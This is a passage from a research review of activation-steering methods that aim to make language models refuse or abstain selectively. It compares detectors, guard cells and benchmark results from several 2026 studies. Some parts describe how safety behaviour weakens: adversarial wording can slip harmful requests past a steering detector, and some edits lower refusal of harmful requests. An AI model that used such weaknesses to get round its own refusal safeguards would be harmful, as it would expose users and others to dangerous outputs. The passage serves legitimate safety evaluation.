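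M contains both the detector and the direction. Steering is selective because M responds differently to different activations, and adding the same r to every prompt would remove that selectivity. The constraint protects only benign prompts that resemble the ones used to build it. If adversarial wording moves a harmful request into the region that benign activations occupy, the push will vanish there too, and the model will respond as it would without steering. This failure is milder than the one Goyal and Daumé found, in which steering made the model less safe.

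### Choosing layers by the sign of the projection

A method can also be selective about where it steers. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, take one direction d and calculate how far the average activation of each class lies along it at every layer. They steer at layer k only if

(μ₊·d)(μ₋·d) < 0,

which means that the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero. If the averages are 3 and −2, the method steers at that layer. If they are 6 and 1, it leaves the layer alone, although the gap is 5 in both cases. The rule therefore depends on where zero happens to be, which Marshall and colleagues argue is arbitrary for refusal.

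Dang and Ngo rotate each activation at the chosen layers without changing its length. In some models, this avoided severe damage to general ability. Qwen2.5-3B kept its 88% accuracy on a small mathematics test, while an earlier rotation method applied at every layer reduced its accuracy to zero. The two methods also rotate activations differently, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the improvement.

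This method is selective over layers but treats every prompt the same. Dang and Ngo try to suppress refusal of harmful requests, which are the guard cell for anyone reducing over-refusal, since refusal should be preserved there. Their main tests support general specificity, but they provide little evidence of control specificity because they have no matched cell of requests that the model should keep refusing.

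### A different direction for each kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal produced similar trade-offs. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, got much better results from such directions by combining them with two detectors. They used a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to begin each reply with a special token marking it as an answer or as one of five kinds of refusal.

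For each category c, they computed a difference-of-means direction r꜀ between prompts in that category and benign prompts, and kept only its largest coordinates. For a new prompt, the category whose refusal token the model considers most likely determines the direction. A probe estimates the probability p(x) that the prompt calls for refusal, and this sets the sign of the push:

h′ = h + αr꜀, with α > 0 if p(x) ≥ θ, and α < 0 otherwise.

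Steering pushes the model away from refusal on prompts classified as benign and towards refusal on the rest. The table shows refusal rates on two tests that include both benign and harmful prompts.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe | 28.0% | 3.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial wording, benign | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial wording, harmful | 20.5% | 44.6% |

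Both kinds of error fell in both tests, which a uniform shift of the threshold can't achieve. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts are close to matched cells. The result with adversarial wording is also encouraging given Goyal and Daumé's findings, although this model started with a low refusal rate. The ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model refused 77.4% of the same harmful requests without steering.

Most of the selectivity probably comes from the probe, which determines whether a prompt is steered towards refusal or away from it. The main comparison does not include the same probe with a single general refusal direction, so it is unclear how much the five categories add. Varying the intervention by task did not make Maskey and colleagues' steering selective.

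The approach may depend heavily on the special training. The category directions had cosine similarities of only −0.01 to 0.12 with directions computed the same way in the base model. When Alagharu and colleagues learned one vector combining all five directions and transferred it to the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model, average over-refusal fell only from 29.4% to 27.9%, and false refusals on XSTest rose from 8.4% to 11.2%.

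General benchmark scores were almost identical with and without steering, often to two decimal places. This is weaker evidence than it seems that steering preserves general ability, because Alagharu and colleagues steer newly generated tokens, whereas such benchmarks usually score answers supplied in advance. The steering may therefore hardly have been applied.

### When the edit works and the detector doesn't

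Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, separate the two parts more clearly than the other studies do. Their method reads the activations in a model's early layers to decide whether to intervene, then uses small trained networks to edit the later layers:

h′ = h + s g(x) Σₖ wₖ(x) eₖ(h).

Here s is a fixed scale, each eₖ is a network that computes an edit, and wₖ(x) is its weight for the prompt. The detector g(x) is zero below a threshold and rises towards 1 above it.

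The target prompts were ones that Gemma-3-4B refused, and the intended new response was a safe reframing of the request. Because these prompts were not benign, success here does not mean less over-refusal. The guard cells held ordinary instructions and a separate set of harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

| | Target prompts refused | Guarded harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
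| Unsteered | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Learned detector | 4.0% | 65.3% |
| Correct labels instead of detector | 0.2% | 81.6% |

Two versions of one-direction steering left refusal of the target prompts at 78.9% and 86.8%, so the learned method was far better at the intended change. These figures probably come from a smaller test, since 78.9% is not a possible share of 500 prompts and both fit a set of 38, but the gap between the methods is too large for this to matter much. Giving the one-direction methods the correct labels protected the guard cells but did not help with the target prompts, because the edit itself was too weak.

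The learned edit had the opposite problem, reducing refusals of the guarded harmful requests by 16 percentage points (16 of the 98 prompts), far outside any reasonable margin. This loss disappeared with the correct labels, partly by definition, because the labels switch the edit off for every guarded prompt. The result shows that the edit can work when something else identifies the right prompts, but not that it would be harmless on the wrong ones.

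In a smaller test, Hinkley and Najafirad added a second detector that could block the edit. Refusals of harmful requests then fell by only 2.6 points, which is consistent with losing one refusal out of 38 prompts. With so few prompts, the true loss could be more than 10%.

The harmful requests in the guard cell also came from a different benchmark than the target prompts, so a detector could partly learn to recognise each benchmark's style. Testing it on matched prompts from one source would show whether it does.

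### Gated abstention with matched questions

For abstention, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, provide one of the better tests of selectivity. They steer models that process images and text, using a few sparse autoencoder features that are more active when a model abstains and a few that are more active when it answers. The steering vector strengthens the first group and weakens the second. A detector scales the push:

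g(x) = σ((u(x) − τ)/T),

where u(x) is the average activity of the abstention features, and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The values of τ and T set where the curve rises and how steeply.

The table shows LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy without and with steering. The last three rows come from MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Answerable questions (guard) | Unanswerable questions (target) |
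|---|---|---|
| The image lacks the evidence (UNK-VQA) | 37.5% to 31.5% | 33.2% to 50.3% |
| The right option is missing | 81.1% to 80.4% | 32.3% to 40.9% |
| The options don't fit the question | 78.8% to 77.9% | 65.3% to 77.4% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% to 75.1% | 78.1% to 84.6% |

On MM-UPD, the guard cells lost about one point while the target cells gained 6 to 12. The estimated losses would fall within a two-point margin, although their confidence intervals might not. On UNK-VQA, the model lost 6 points on answerable questions, so steering was not selective by that standard.

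Hasanov and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the model's score for the "unanswerable" option, which directly tests for a threshold shift. On UNK-VQA, accuracy on answerable questions was 31.2%, about the same as with steering, but correct abstention rose only to 43.3%. Steering therefore did more than move the threshold. But when the right option was missing, the model got both questions in a pair right more often with the constant (37.5%) than with steering (30.2%).

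Methods that reject an answer when the model seems uncertain also compared well with steering. On the same paired measure, the best of them scored higher than steering when the right option was missing (41.3% against 30.2%) and when the options didn't fit the question (49.4% against 45.5%). Steering scored higher only when the question didn't fit the image (57.6% against 54.9%).

The features came from a separate set of artificial questions. A quarter of the unanswerable ones lacked the right option, so a shortage of such examples at the start doesn't explain the weak result on that kind of question. But Hasanov and colleagues used only the examples on which the unsteered model already abstained, and LLaVA seldom abstains when an option is missing. The examples they kept may have been weighted toward questions that didn't match their images.

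Transfer to text was similarly uneven. In Qwen3.5-2B, features from unanswerable mathematics problems raised correct abstention on other mathematics tests from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the harmonic mean of these two rates fell from 61.1% to 59.9%. The detector and the steering vector use the same abstention features, so both fail if those features don't capture why a question is unanswerable.
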